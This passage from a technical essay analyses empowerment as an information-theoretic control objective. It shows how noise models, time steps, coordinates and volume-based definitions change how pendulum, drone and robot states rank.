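|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 18.6 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| Hanging | 8.8 | 0.52 | 4.6 |

The upright position has the larger top gain and the hanging position has the larger product of gains, so by the rule for two directions their order reverses exactly once. With a noise variance of 1 in both readings, the reversal occurs near P = 12.9.

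| Power limit P | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 1 | 2.15 bits | 1.64 bits |
| 5 | 3.28 bits | 2.91 bits |
| 12.9 | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits |
| 100 | 6.36 bits | 6.77 bits |

As P grows further, the lead of the hanging position approaches half a bit.

Unit noise means sensor errors of 1 radian and 1 radian per second. If the errors are 1 degree and 1 degree per second instead, the crossing falls from P = 12.9 to about P = 0.004, a factor of about 3,283. For any P between these values, the choice between the two pairs of sensors determines which position has the higher score.

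The time step has an even larger effect on where the crossing lies. With the same three pushes and unit noise, shortening Δt from 0.7 to 0.1 seconds moves the crossing from 12.9 to about 25,000. The crossing is much lower with the four-step matrix behind the published landscapes than with the three-step one. With Δt at 0.7 seconds and unit noise, it lies near 1.2 using the four-step matrix as printed, or near 2.4 after restoring a factor of Δt that the printed version omits.

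These calculations show how the reversal arises in this kind of model, but they do not reconstruct the published landscapes. With g/l = 9.81 and Δt = 0.7, the hanging position is a local peak even at very low power P, so a greedy controller would never leave it, whereas the published pendulum did. A smaller g/l fits better. With g/l = 1, the three-step matrix makes the hanging position the lowest point of the whole landscape at low P and the highest at high P, and the two rest positions have equal empowerment at P = 12.2.

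### Weak and strong agents, or a faulty approximation

Salge and colleagues offered two readings of the inversion. One is based on their observation that the ridge appears at roughly the power at which the pendulum no longer needs to swing back and forth to reach the top. If that is more than a coincidence, they wrote, the inversion reflects a real change in the system. The 2013 review develops this idea, explaining that an agent with a weak motor has to manoeuvre into a favourable position, whereas a strong one can stay at the bottom because it can get anywhere from there by force.

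The other possible explanation is that the approximation fails. In the same 2012 paper, Salge and colleagues say that most problems with the pendulum's behaviour, and most disagreements between methods of computing empowerment, arise when the power or the time step is too large. For a pendulum with low power, all the methods they compared scored the hanging position low and the upright position high.

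The calculation gives two reasons to doubt the first reading. One is that the crossing depends on the sensors, while the ability to lift a pendulum does not. A constant push can take the pendulum from the bottom to the top in one go only if it produces an acceleration of at least 0.72 g/l, where g/l is the greatest acceleration gravity can produce. The motor in *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026) produces at most 0.31 g/l, so its pendulum needs several swings. With sensors accurate to 1 degree and 1 degree per second, the ranking reverses when a typical push is less than half a percent of g/l, so the reversal does not require a strong agent.

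The other reason is that the crossing hardly depends on gravity. It occurs at P = 12.9 when g/l is 9.81 and at P = 12.2 when g/l is 1. In both cases, a typical push at the crossing is about 2 radians per second squared. That is less than a third of what is needed to lift the pendulum directly when g/l is 9.81, but more than enough when g/l is 1. If the reversal marked the point at which force makes manoeuvring unnecessary, it would move with the strength of gravity.

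"Strong" could instead mean strong relative to the noise, so that an agent is strong if it can detect the difference its pushes make. Such an agent does have a second usable direction. But this is a different claim from the one about the hammer, because an agent may be able to detect small effects without being able to reach the top.

That leaves the approximation, which has two separate weaknesses.

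The first weakness is that the matrix describes only the response to small pushes. Salge and colleagues require the response to be close to linear over the range of actions the agent might use, but they give no bounds on the error. Tiomkin and colleagues restrict their 2023 analysis to weak control, partly because the problem is trivial if an agent has unlimited force and can push the system anywhere. At the crossing with unit noise, P is far outside the linear range. The action distribution that achieves the capacity at the upright position would spread the final angle with a standard deviation of about 195 degrees. The effect of gravity changes direction over such a distance, but the matrix treats it as constant. With the finer sensors, the spread at the crossing is only 3.4 degrees, which is small enough for the linear approximation. The reversal still occurs when all the pushes are this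 small, so the first weakness alone cannot explain it.

The second weakness is that the model holds the pendulum's speed and the pull of gravity constant for 0.7 seconds, which is about a third of a full oscillation for a hanging pendulum one metre long. Near the top, the model therefore misses most of the growth that gravity gives to an early push. Near the bottom, it lets the pendulum travel too far before gravity pulls it back, which exaggerates the effect of the pushes. With the same three small pushes and exact motion, the product of the squared gains would be about 87 for the upright position and 0.02 for the hanging one, whereas the three-step matrix gives 2.3 and 4.6.

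The calculation with exact motion can cover every horizon if the agent may vary its push continuously. Write x for the horizon multiplied by √(g/l). The product of the squared gains is then proportional to

- sinh²x − x² for the upright position, and
- x² − sin²x for the hanging position,

with the same constant in both cases. The first expression is larger for every positive x. The largest gain is also larger at the top, because the effect of an early push grows exponentially there, while at the bottom it merely oscillates. By the rule for two directions, the upright position then leads at every ratio of P to N. This remains true for any horizon, and for any noise levels in the two sensors as long as their errors are independent.

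In the linear model, the two rest positions never swap ranks in empowerment when the motion is computed accurately. The crossing at P = 12.9 comes from the size of the time steps. The ridge in the published landscapes probably has the same cause, since those landscapes come from the same kind of matrix. However, the calculation compares only the two rest positions, not the states around them.

Tiomkin and colleagues avoid this problem by using millisecond steps. When they repeatedly cut the time step to a quarter of its length, the maximum empowerment converged. With g/l at 9.81, the exact formula for their half-second horizon gives the upright position a lead that approaches 0.47 bits at high ratios, whereas the three-step matrix, with its long steps, gave the hanging position a lead of half a bit. With torque limited to 1 newton metre in either direction, their pendulum swings back and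 forth for about 13 seconds and then balances at the top.

This does not rule out a real reversal under large pushes, which the linear model cannot represent with any time step. The model predicts that the gap between two states stays constant as P grows. In a real pendulum with an extremely strong motor, gravity would hardly matter, and the gap between top and bottom should shrink towards zero. Finding out whether the order changes at intermediate motor strengths would require a method that follows large pushes through the full equations of motion.

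Chung and colleagues' controller partly accounts for large pushes. It calculates the gains around the sequence of pushes it plans to make, whereas earlier controllers calculated them around no pushes at all. The matrix still describes small deviations, but from a course that may include large pushes. A simulated one-legged hopper using this controller recovered from a fall and settled in a crouch, which surprised the researchers because they had expected standing upright to be more controllable. Whether the crouch would still have higher empowerment at a different noise level depends on the gains in the two postures. If the crouch has the largest gain, the most usable directions and the larger product of gains, the result may well be robust. If it has only some of these advantages, the result could depend on the small amount of noise that keeps the capacity finite.

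## What remains when the assumed noise shrinks to zero

A modeller who adds noise only to keep empowerment finite will want the noise to be too small to matter. Every score goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero, but the difference between two states' scores may approach a fixed value, and an agent needs only that difference to compare the states. Whether the difference approaches a fixed value depends on the two states' reachable sets, which are all the outcomes the agent can bring about from each state within the horizon.

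### Log volume minus the noise

Take one action and one reading again, with Gaussian noise of variance N, but confine the action to a fixed range instead of capping its mean square. Without noise, the possible outcomes would fill an interval of length L. The capacity is the largest possible h(S) minus h(S|A), and h(S|A) is still ½ log₂(2πeN). If the noise is much smaller than L, adding it to the outcome hardly changes the outcome's distribution. So h(S) is close to the entropy of the outcome itself, which is largest when all points of the interval are equally likely, and is then log₂ L. This gives

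C ≈ log₂ L − ½ log₂(2πeN) = log₂(L / 4.13√N).

Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of cells that fit into the interval, if each cell is 4.13 noise standard deviations wide.

Joel Smith, who computed capacities for inputs of limited size in 1971, noticed this pattern in his plots and gave the same explanation. The step that needs proof is replacing h(S) with the entropy of the noiseless outcome. Jog and Anantharam gave the proof in *A Geometric Analysis of the AWGN channel with a (σ, ρ)-Power Constraint* (2015) and showed that the error shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of N.

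With several readings, the reachable set has a dimension d and a d-dimensional volume V. If each reading has noise variance N, the formula becomes

C ≈ log₂ V − d log₂ √N − 2.05 d.

As the noise shrinks to zero, the capacity for any convex reachable set approaches the log volume of the set minus the entropy of the noise. *A Sphere Packing Bound for Vector Gaussian Fading Channels* (Favano, Ferrari and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an upper and a lower bound that meet in the limit. The upper bound comes from thickening the set by the radius of a ball of noise and counting how many such balls fit inside. The thickening adds an amount that depends on the surface, edges and widths of the set, and this amount vanishes with the noise, leaving only the original volume. The lower bound comes from spreading the outcomes evenly over the set. For a set of volume V in d dimensions, with noise variance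 N in each dimension, it is (d/2) log₂(1 + V^(2/d)/(2πeN)), as derived in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Capacity of Amplitude-Constrained MIMO Channels* (Dytso, Goldenbaum and colleagues, 2017). *The Capacity of Fading Vector Gaussian Channels Under Amplitude Constraints* (2022) explicitly writes the limit of this lower bound as the log volume minus the noise entropy.

The small-noise formula is inaccurate when the reachable set is only a few noise widths across. Liu, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Support Transitions of the Amplitude-Constrained Gaussian Channel*, computed capacities for such short intervals with guaranteed error limits. The table compares these capacities with the formula and an upper bound that Dytso and colleagues use, which adds one to the number of cells before taking the logarithm.

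| Length of interval, in noise standard deviations | Small-noise formula | Capacity | Formula with one cell added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 5 | 0.27 bits | 1.12 bits | 1.14 bits |
| 6 | 0.54 bits | 1.27 bits | 1.29 bits |
| 7.8 | 0.92 bits | 1.51 bits | 1.53 bits |

For an interval 4 standard deviations long, the small-noise formula gives a negative number of bits. The formula always gives too low a value, but the error shrinks as the interval grows. At 100 standard deviations, the error is at most 0.06 bits.

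### When the noise cancels

Suppose the reachable sets of states X and Y have the same dimension, and the noise is the same in both states. The noise terms in the two scores are then equal, and the difference between the scores approaches

log₂(V_X / V_Y).

This doesn't contain N at all. (Under a power limit, the product of the gains has the role of the volume, which is why the gap between two states stopped changing at high ratios of P to N.)

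The relative noise levels of the sensors also cancel, because noise with covariance Σ has the same entropy, ½ log₂((2πe)^d det Σ), in both states. The pendulum model assumes equal noise in angle and speed, which can therefore affect the ranking at moderate noise but not as the noise shrinks to zero.

If the dimensions differ, the noise doesn't cancel. Each halving of the noise standard deviation adds d bits to a score, where d is the dimension, so the option with the higher dimension eventually scores higher whatever the two volumes are. Under a power limit, the same is true of the option with more usable directions. With a noise standard deviation of 1 millimetre, a train that can stop anywhere on a kilometre of straight track has 17.9 bits of empowerment, while a microscope stage that can move anywhere within a square centimetre has about 3.5. With 1 nanometre, the train has 37.8 bits and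 the stage 42.4.

Information theorists define the dimension of a random quantity by rounding it down to the nearest multiple of 1/k, computing the entropy of the rounded value, and dividing by log k. The limit for large k is the information dimension, which is 1 for a quantity spread along a line and 2 for one spread over a surface. *Explicit and almost sure conditions for K/2 degrees of freedom* (2014) gives this definition and links it to the growth of entropy at low noise. *Exact Degrees of Freedom of Spatially Sparse MIMO Channels Without Prior CSI* (2026) states that any fixed noise covariance gives the same growth rate, because invertible linear maps leave the dimension unchanged. The higher dimension therefore still gives more empowerment as the noise shrinks to zero, even if a modeller rescales the readings or gives one sensor more noise than another.

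But the microscope stage ranks above the train only when the noise standard deviation is below 24 nanometres, and nobody measures a train's position that finely. A ranking that holds in the limit is relevant to an actual machine only if its noise is already small enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

### How many actions the best distribution uses

Smith proved that for one bounded action with Gaussian noise, the distribution that achieves the capacity uses only finitely many action values, or levels, whereas the small-noise formula assumes that the agent spreads its outcomes evenly over the reachable set. Liu and colleagues show that the two extreme values are best as long as the interval of allowed actions is at most 3.33 noise standard deviations long. Beyond that length a third level appears in the middle, and at 5.81 standard deviations it splits in two.

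In *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, Abbott and Machta (2017) derived that, for long intervals, the number of levels K grows in proportion to L to the power 4/3, where L is the interval's length in noise standard deviations. The capacity is therefore roughly ¾ log K. Their argument starts from evenly spaced levels. If the spacing is small compared with the noise, the readings are almost uniformly distributed, and the gaps reduce the entropy only by an exponentially small amount. Near the ends of the interval, though, the best levels stay a fixed distance apart, with the second about 2.7 standard deviations from the first. Abbott and Machta treat the density of levels as a smooth function that must match this spacing at the edge, and they find that it rises as the cube root of the distance from the edge. Integrating the density over the interval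 gives the power 4/3.

The exponent 4/3 remains unproved. In *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support*, Wang (2025) calls the derivation a "physicist's proof" and proves that K grows faster than L, which refutes an earlier conjecture of proportional growth. *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (2026) gives the best known bounds on K as L√(log L) and L², and L^(4/3) lies between them. Numerical experiments can't easily settle the exponent, because rival distributions differ by amounts close to rounding error. In *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, Barletta and Dytso (2026) argue that the exponents found in such experiments reflect each algorithm's tolerance. An input that comes within 1/L of capacity needs a number of levels proportional only to L√(log L).

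None of this changes the capacity in the small-noise limit, but it makes the number of actions in an optimised distribution a bad estimate of the number of options an agent has. If the 4/3 law is right, most of the levels lie much closer together than the noise, so a single reading would not be enough to tell neighbouring ones apart.

### Empowerment as log volume

If only volume matters in the limit, one could leave the noise out and define empowerment by the volume. Daubt and Redder do this in C-STEP. (The first author's e-mail address has the spelling Daudt.) They replace the capacity with the largest differential entropy that the agent's actions can give to the next state:

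E(s) = max over p(u) of h(next state | s),

where u is the agent's control. Since a uniform distribution has the largest entropy, this equals the logarithm of the volume of the reachable set. For a robot among obstacles, they count only states that the robot can reach at the end of the horizon without hitting anything on the way. The discrete counterpart is the counting rule for deterministic grids, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) also proves.

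Under this definition, a reachable set with fewer dimensions than the space around it scores minus infinity, however large it is. In a two-dimensional world, a train on a metre of track and a train on a kilometre of track both get this score because their reachable sets have zero area. A bicycle that has fallen over and can't move gets it too. Chung and colleagues keep a small amount of noise on the final state, which gives each of the three a different finite score.

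To estimate the volume for a given state, Daubt and Redder's algorithm works as follows.

1. Sample a number of control sequences and simulate where each would take the robot.
2. Separate the final positions of trajectories that hit an obstacle from those of trajectories that don't.
3. Estimate the whole reachable region by the convex hull of the endpoints, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them.
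4. Group the endpoints of the colliding trajectories into clusters and take the convex hull of each cluster.
5. Subtract the volume of the clusters from that of the whole region and take the logarithm.

The last subtraction can remove places that are reachable by definition, because a safe trajectory and a colliding one may end in the same place. Daubt and Redder consider the horizon more critical than the number of samples. If it is too long, every trajectory hits something. They suggest setting it to the time the robot needs to stop from its highest speed.

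They use the result to reward a learning robot. At each step the robot receives

r = r_d · log(cV),

where r_d is a task reward between 0 and 1 that falls off exponentially with the distance to the target, V is the collision-free reachable volume, and c is a positive number that the user chooses. In a maze with a short narrow path and a long wide one, a ball trained on the task reward alone took the narrow path and collided more often, while one trained on the combined reward took the wide path.

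The larger test used a simulated drone in a space of 5 by 2.5 by 2 metres, with an obstacle whose width and position changed in every episode. The algorithm sampled 150 trajectories over a one-second horizon. Daubt and Redder then tested the trained drones on 100 maps.

| Reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With log volume, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
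| With log volume, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With log volume, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The drone with c = 1 also spent 73% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the drone without the volume term, and the one with c = 0.5 spent 86% less.

With 100 maps per drone, the difference between 82% and 89% is about 1.4 standard errors and could well be chance. The difference between 82% and 99% is more than four standard errors, so the volume term very probably helped there. The test doesn't show that the term helps more than an ordinary penalty for flying close to walls. Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they ran no significance tests and didn't compare their method with other methods for safe learning.

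### A long corridor and a square room

Daubt and Redder justify their definition with an argument in the appendix that the best state doesn't depend on the noise. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to the next state and write the capacity as

C = max h(next state) − ln(ε√(2πe)).

The second term is the same for every state. If the first term doesn't contain ε, the same state has the highest capacity for every ε, so one can leave out the noise when comparing states.

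However, the first term should be the entropy of the next state with the noise added, and they have left the noise out. This is Smith's approximation again, which is exact only as the noise goes to zero. At any nonzero noise level, the noise spreads outcomes beyond the edges of the reachable set, and this spread is proportionally much larger for a thin set than for a compact one.

For example, suppose an agent can reach every point of a corridor 10 metres long and 10 centimetres wide from state X, and every point of a square room with sides of 1.2 metres from state Y. The corridor has an area of 1 square metre and the room 1.44, so the room's log volume is 0.53 bits greater. If we count outcomes in square cells with sides of 40 centimetres, the corridor has 25 outcomes, because it is one cell wide and 25 long, and the room has 3 × 3 = 9. With 1-centimetre cells, the corridor has 10,000 outcomes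 and the room has 14,400.

Gaussian noise also produces the reversal, so it doesn't depend on the cells. For a rectangle with equal, independent noise in both directions, the capacity is the sum of the capacities of the two sides. Each side is an interval, whose capacity Dytso and colleagues bound from above and below. For the 10-centimetre side at a noise level of 2 centimetres, Liu and colleagues give the capacity itself, 1.12 bits. These results give the following ranges.

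| Noise standard deviation | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 4.64 to 4.97 bits | 3.24 to 3.93 bits |
| 2 cm | 8.04 to 8.05 bits | 7.73 to 7.91 bits |
| 1 cm | 9.31 to 9.70 bits | 9.72 to 9.82 bits |
| 1 mm | 15.84 to 15.90 bits | 16.36 to 16.37 bits |

The ranges never overlap, so the corridor certainly has more empowerment when the assumed noise is 2 centimetres, and the room has more when it is 1 centimetre. The two are probably equal near 1.4 centimetres. A robot that locates itself by satellite, with errors of metres, has more empowerment in the corridor, while one that a laboratory tracks to the millimetre has more in the room.

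Abbott and Machta describe the same effect for a region that is much longer in one direction than in the other. While the noise is at least as large as the short side, only the long side contributes to the growth in the number of levels. Once the noise is smaller than the short side, the growth rate doubles. Log volume includes the full length of the short side even when the noise is larger.

The room may still be the better place for a drone. A robot in a corridor 10 centimetres wide is never more than 5 centimetres from a wall, so a measure that heavily penalises thin regions is useful for avoiding collisions. This supports using log volume as a safety score, but it doesn't show that log volume ranks states as empowerment would at a real drone's noise level.

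### The scale inside the coefficient c

The coefficient c in log(cV) converts the reachable set's volume V into a number of options, because cV is the number of cells of volume 1/c that fit into the set. Without c, the logarithm of a volume in cubic metres would not count options, and it would be negative for any volume below one cubic metre. In the small-noise formula, the cells have sides of 4.13 noise standard deviations. Setting the volume of these cells equal to 1/c gives the noise level that corresponds to each value of c in the drone test, if V is in cubic metres.

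| c | Side of one cell | Corresponding noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 cm | 11 cm |
| 1 | 1 m | 24 cm |
| 0.5 | 1.26 m | 30 cm |

The definition includes no noise, but its free parameter c affects the score in the same way as a noise level. However, log(cV) is not the capacity at that noise level. With c = 1, log volume is higher for the room than for the corridor, whereas the capacity at a noise level of 24 centimetres is more than one bit higher for the corridor.

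If the robot sought only empowerment, c would make no difference, since it adds the same constant to every score. But here the robot multiplies the score by the task reward, r_d, so c affects its choice. Suppose a drone can fly to a tight spot near the target, where r_d is 0.5 and the reachable volume is 2 cubic metres, or stay in the open, where r_d is 0.3 and the volume is 8. With c = 10 and natural logarithms, the product is 0.5 × ln 20 = 1.50 for the tight spot and 0.3 × ln 80 = 1.31 for the open one. With c = 0.5, it is 0.5 × ln 1 = 0 for the tight spot and 0.3 × ln 4 = 0.42 for the open one. The preference switches at c = 4. A smaller c makes the drone more cautious, as Daubt and Redder say and their success rates suggest.

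By their own formula, the reward log(cV) is positive when the reachable volume V exceeds 1/c, although they say that a positive average reward after training shows that the volume is larger than c on average. For the drone with c = 0.5, a positive reward at a given moment therefore indicates a reachable volume of more than 2 cubic metres, not just more than 0.5. This helps explain the success rates, since a smaller c requires more room.

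The value of c also has no meaning without a unit of volume. If a programmer keeps c = 1 but works in cubic centimetres, every logarithm rises by 13.8. The difference between a volume of 2 cubic metres and one of 8 is then small compared with the score, and the drone's behaviour will depend on little except its distance to the target.

### Which variables the volume includes

Daubt and Redder define empowerment by the volume of reachable states, and a drone's state includes its velocity. Their algorithm, however, records only final positions. The starting velocity still affects the score, because a drone flying fast towards a wall has fewer safe trajectories. But the score doesn't measure the range of velocities the drone could end with.

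The choice of which variables to count can change how states rank. Suppose a vehicle on a straight road can start from state X or state Y. From X it can reach any position in a 2-metre range and any final speed in a range of 1 metre per second. From Y it can reach any position in a 1-metre range and any final speed in a range of 3 metres per second. In both cases, it can reach every combination of position and speed within those ranges. X has twice the reachable volume of Y if only position is counted, but Y has the larger volume, 3 units to 2, if speed is counted too.

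Csaky notes that in deterministic discrete worlds, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable values of whichever future variable one chooses. If that variable is a sensor reading, the capacity equals that of the full state only if every reachable state produces a different reading. Shah and colleagues choose the variable explicitly, using a matrix that selects the state components the agent is trying to control. Such a selection is legitimate because Salge and colleagues define empowerment as covering both an agent's control over the world and its ability to sense that control.

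Leaving a variable out is still an assumption about noise, because it has the same effect on the capacity as measuring that variable with a sensor whose independent noise is infinite. A score based on the volume of reachable positions therefore assumes vanishing noise in the position and infinite noise in the velocity.

### Why volume depends on coordinates

An invertible change of coordinates leaves mutual information unchanged but can change volume. If a matrix H transforms the outcomes, their differential entropy changes by log |det H|, as Dytso and colleagues note in deriving their lower bound. For a linear change, such as from metres to centimetres, this amount is the same in every state, so the ranking of states by volume stays the same.

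A nonlinear change of coordinates stretches some regions more than others, so it can change which state has the larger reachable set even though a robot's possible movements stay the same. Suppose the robot's position is given either by two distances on a rectangular map or by its distance and direction from a beacon. From state X, the robot can reach all points between 1 and 2 metres from the beacon in a 1-radian sector. From state Y, it can reach all points between 10 and 11 metres away in a 0.2-radian sector. On the map, the reachable areas are 1.5 square metres for X and 2.1 for Y. In terms of distance and angle, the volumes are 1 for X and 0.2 for Y.

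This conflict doesn't arise when the model includes noise, because a change of coordinates transforms the noise together with the outcomes. Abbott and Machta measure length and volume in standard deviations of the noise at each point, which gives the same result in any coordinates. If the robot's position errors are equally large everywhere on the map, the volume in noise units is proportional to the area on the map, and Y has higher empowerment in the small-noise limit. If the robot instead measures its distance and direction from the beacon with constant errors, the right volume to use is the one in distance and angle, and X has higher empowerment. Treating the volume in one set of coordinates as empowerment therefore assumes that the noise is uniform in those coordinates.

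## Sensor noise, actuator noise and noise that varies with the state

The linear model S = TA + Z adds all its noise at the sensor, after the action has had its effect. Real machines are also noisy earlier on. A motor may deliver slightly more or less torque than the controller asks for, and gusts of wind may push a drone about while its propellers are doing the same. The gains that carry the action to the outcome then carry the noise as well. If W is this actuator noise and Z is the sensor noise, the model becomes

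S = T(A + W) + Z.

Take one action and one reading with gain g, and let W and Z now stand for the variances of the two kinds of noise. The total noise in the reading has variance g²W + Z, so the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/(g²W + Z)).

Without actuator noise, this is the earlier formula with Z in place of N. Without sensor noise, the gain cancels and the score is ½ log₂(1 + P/W) for any nonzero gain.

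### A ceiling that more gain cannot raise

With P = 1, the formula gives these scores in bits:

| Gain | Sensor noise only (Z = 0.01) | Actuator noise only (W = 0.01) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 6.64 | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 9.97 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Empowerment keeps rising with the gain when there is only sensor noise, but levels off at 3.33 bits when there is also actuator noise, because a larger gain amplifies the motor's errors as much as its intended movements.

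If all the noise is in the motors, a robot arm that can sweep across a room has the same empowerment as one that can barely move, because a perfect sensor registers the weak arm's tiny movements as clearly as the strong arm's large ones. Their empowerment would also be equal without any noise, but it would be infinite.

With several directions, and actuator noise of equal variance W in each of them, the floor for channel i in the water-filling procedure has height W + Z/gᵢ². Actuator noise thus raises every floor by the same amount. If there is no sensor noise, all the floors are level, the power spreads evenly, and an agent with k controllable directions scores

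C = (k/2) log₂(1 + P/(kW)).

The gains have disappeared, leaving only the number of directions. For example, suppose state X offers one direction with a gain of 10, state Y offers two directions with a gain of 1 each, and P is 1.

| Noise | X: one gain of 10 | Y: two gains of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise of variance 1 | 3.33 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Actuator noise of variance 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.58 bits |

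The two rows have the same power limit and noise variance and differ only in where the noise enters. With sensor noise alone, X leads until P is 396 times the noise variance, whereas Y leads at every power with actuator noise alone. If the actuator noise has variance 1, adding sensor noise with a variance above 0.21 is enough to put X ahead again.

If the noise is the same in two states, it cancels from the difference in their empowerment as it shrinks to zero, leaving the log ratio of their reachable volumes. But actuator noise scatters the readings more where the gains are larger, and the extra scatter exactly offsets the extra volume. If all the noise is in the actuators, two states with the same number of controllable directions have equal empowerment, however small the noise is.

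If every actuator is noisy, the noise affects every direction in which the agent can move the outcome, so the capacity is finite even with a perfect sensor. That capacity is also independent of the units of the readings, because P and W are both in units of the action.

Engineers have found the same ceiling in radio links. In the ideal model, capacity keeps growing with the signal-to-noise ratio. *Capacity Limits and Multiplexing Gains of MIMO Channels with Transceiver Impairments* (2012) proves that capacity has a finite upper limit once the model includes the distortion a physical transmitter adds to its signal. *On the MIMO Capacity with Residual Transceiver Hardware Impairments* (2014) also finds a ceiling, using an impairment model supported by experiments. The ceiling remains if antennas are added at only one end, but disappears if the number of antennas grows at both ends in a fixed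 ratio, because this adds usable directions.

Distortion of this kind grows with the signal, and a motor may likewise be less exact when it pushes harder. If W is always 1% of P, an agent with one controllable direction never has more than 3.33 bits of empowerment, however strong its motor is. With constant W, a stronger motor would increase empowerment.

### Why the pendulum needs a noisy sensor

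A random torque on a pendulum's hinge has the same effect as an equal torque from the motor. Tiomkin and colleagues include such a disturbance, which they call process noise, in their equations of motion. In their 2023 preprint, they point out that it passes through the same gains as the control signal, and conclude that comparing the empowerment of different states requires including observation noise.

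A pendulum has two controllable directions in every state, so with process noise alone, the formula for k directions gives every state the same empowerment, log₂(1 + P/(2W)). An agent that seeks empowerment then has no reason to leave the bottom.

In the version published in 2024, Tiomkin and colleagues write the total noise as the process noise, multiplied by its own gain matrix, plus the observation noise. But their capacity formula contains only the gains of the control signal and noise of variance 1, so as printed it describes a pendulum with a noisy sensor and an exact motor. The algorithm also leaves out the process noise when the agent chooses its next action, on the grounds that its effect averages out in the linear approximation.

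The agent swung a 1-kilogram, 1-metre pendulum to the top in about 13 seconds, using a half-second horizon and at most 1 newton metre of torque. It used the full torque on the way up and only very small torques to hold the pendulum at the top. With two related measures, which count the effect of a single early push instead of a whole sequence, the swing-up took about 10 seconds. The same method balances a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a cart with a motor that moves only the cart.

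When a pendulum has sensor noise but no process noise, the upright position has higher empowerment than the hanging one at every noise level. Actuator noise can reverse this order. The following table gives results for the same pendulum and horizon, with sensors accurate to 1 degree and 1 degree per second. P is 0.5, the value for a steady torque of 1 newton metre over half a second.

| Actuator noise W, as a share of P | Upright | Hanging |
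|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.27 bits | 5.72 bits |
| 0.1% | 5.47 bits | 5.45 bits |
| 1% | 4.03 bits | 4.39 bits |
| 10% | 2.19 bits | 2.37 bits |
| 100% | 0.56 bits | 0.57 bits |

The order changes when W is about 0.11% of P, equivalent to a random torque about 3% as strong as the agent's own. At lower W, the upright position leads because gravity amplifies every push in its strong direction. Gravity also amplifies the random torque, so actuator noise removes most of this advantage. Sensor noise is still the main limit in the weak direction, where the hanging position has the larger gain. As W grows further, the landscape flattens and the two scores approach each other again.

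With sensor noise of 1 radian and 1 radian per second, as in the experiment, the published ranking of the two positions does not reverse at this P. The weak direction gets no power in either position, and the upright position has the higher empowerment at any level of actuator noise. If the same pendulum had better sensors, ranking the positions would also require knowing how noisy the motor was.

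### Heavy damping and perfect sensors

Tiomkin and colleagues had already modelled the two kinds of noise separately in 2017, for linear systems in continuous time. They found that with a perfect sensor, the capacity stays finite however long the horizon is, even for unstable systems, in which the effect of a push grows exponentially. The effect of a random disturbance grows at the same rate, so the ratio of the two effects has a finite limit.

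They also simulated systems with more and more damping. As the damping increased, empowerment approached about 1.98 bits rather than zero, regardless of how long the agent had control. Damping weakens the effect of each push, but it suppresses the noise just as much, and a perfect sensor can still read the small movements that remain. With any fixed amount of sensor noise, empowerment would fall to zero once the movements became much smaller than the noise.

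In the 2017 model, the variance of the sensor noise grows in proportion to the horizon, as if the sensor's errors accumulated while the system ran. Tiomkin and colleagues note that this growth alone would reduce the capacity to zero over an infinite horizon. In the later pendulum model, the sensor noise has the same variance at every horizon. How the sensor's error depends on time is therefore a further assumption, and it affects which horizon gives the highest score.

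### Radians and radians per second

When a modeller gives a pendulum's angle and speed the same noise variance, the speed sensor's assumed accuracy depends on the unit of time. Errors of 0.1 radians and 0.1 radians per second are numerically equal, but if time is measured in tenths of a second, the same speed error becomes 0.01. To make the two numbers equal again, the modeller would have to assume a speed sensor with ten times the error.

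Such a change can alter the ranking of states. Suppose that from state X, one unit of action changes the final angle by 0.3 radians and the final speed by 0.5 radians per second. From state Y, it changes them by 0.1 and 1. There is only one action, so the capacity is ½ log₂ of 1 plus P times the sum of the two squared effects, each divided by the noise variance of its sensor. With P = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 in both readings, the scores are:

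| Unit of time | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.56 bits | 3.34 bits |
| Tenth of a second | 1.68 bits | 0.79 bits |

For a real robot, the modeller should use the errors of its actual sensors, which are rarely equal. Many machines have no separate speed sensor and calculate speed from two successive angle readings. If each reading has an error of 1 degree and they are 10 milliseconds apart, the error in the speed is 141 degrees per second. The angle and speed errors also have a correlation of 0.71, because both depend on the latest angle reading. Whitening can handle unequal and correlated noise, but the modeller must first know the full covariance matrix.

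A model with a single sensor reading avoids the problem. In the linked pendulums of Shah and colleagues, each agent senses only its own angle, so there is no ratio between two sensors to choose, but changes in speed no longer count toward empowerment.

### An agent that avoids unpredictable neighbours

Noise may also be stronger in some states than in others. A wheeled robot moves predictably on a smooth floor but not on ice. In such systems, an empowerment score has to account for both how far the agent can move the outcome and how much noise obscures the result.

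The simplified objective that Chung and colleagues maximise omits the entropy of the noise, so it would mislead when noise varies with the state. In one dimension the objective is ½ ln(g²P + N), which rises with N. Suppose g²P is 1 in two states, and the noise variance is 0.01 in one and 1 in the other. The objective is then 0.005 nats in the quiet state and 0.35 nats in the noisy one, although the true capacities are 3.33 bits and 0.5 bits. In their 2024 version, Tiomkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a television showing white noise. An agent that maximised only the variety of outcomes would sit in front of it, but the picture adds nothing to empowerment unless the agent can control the pixels.

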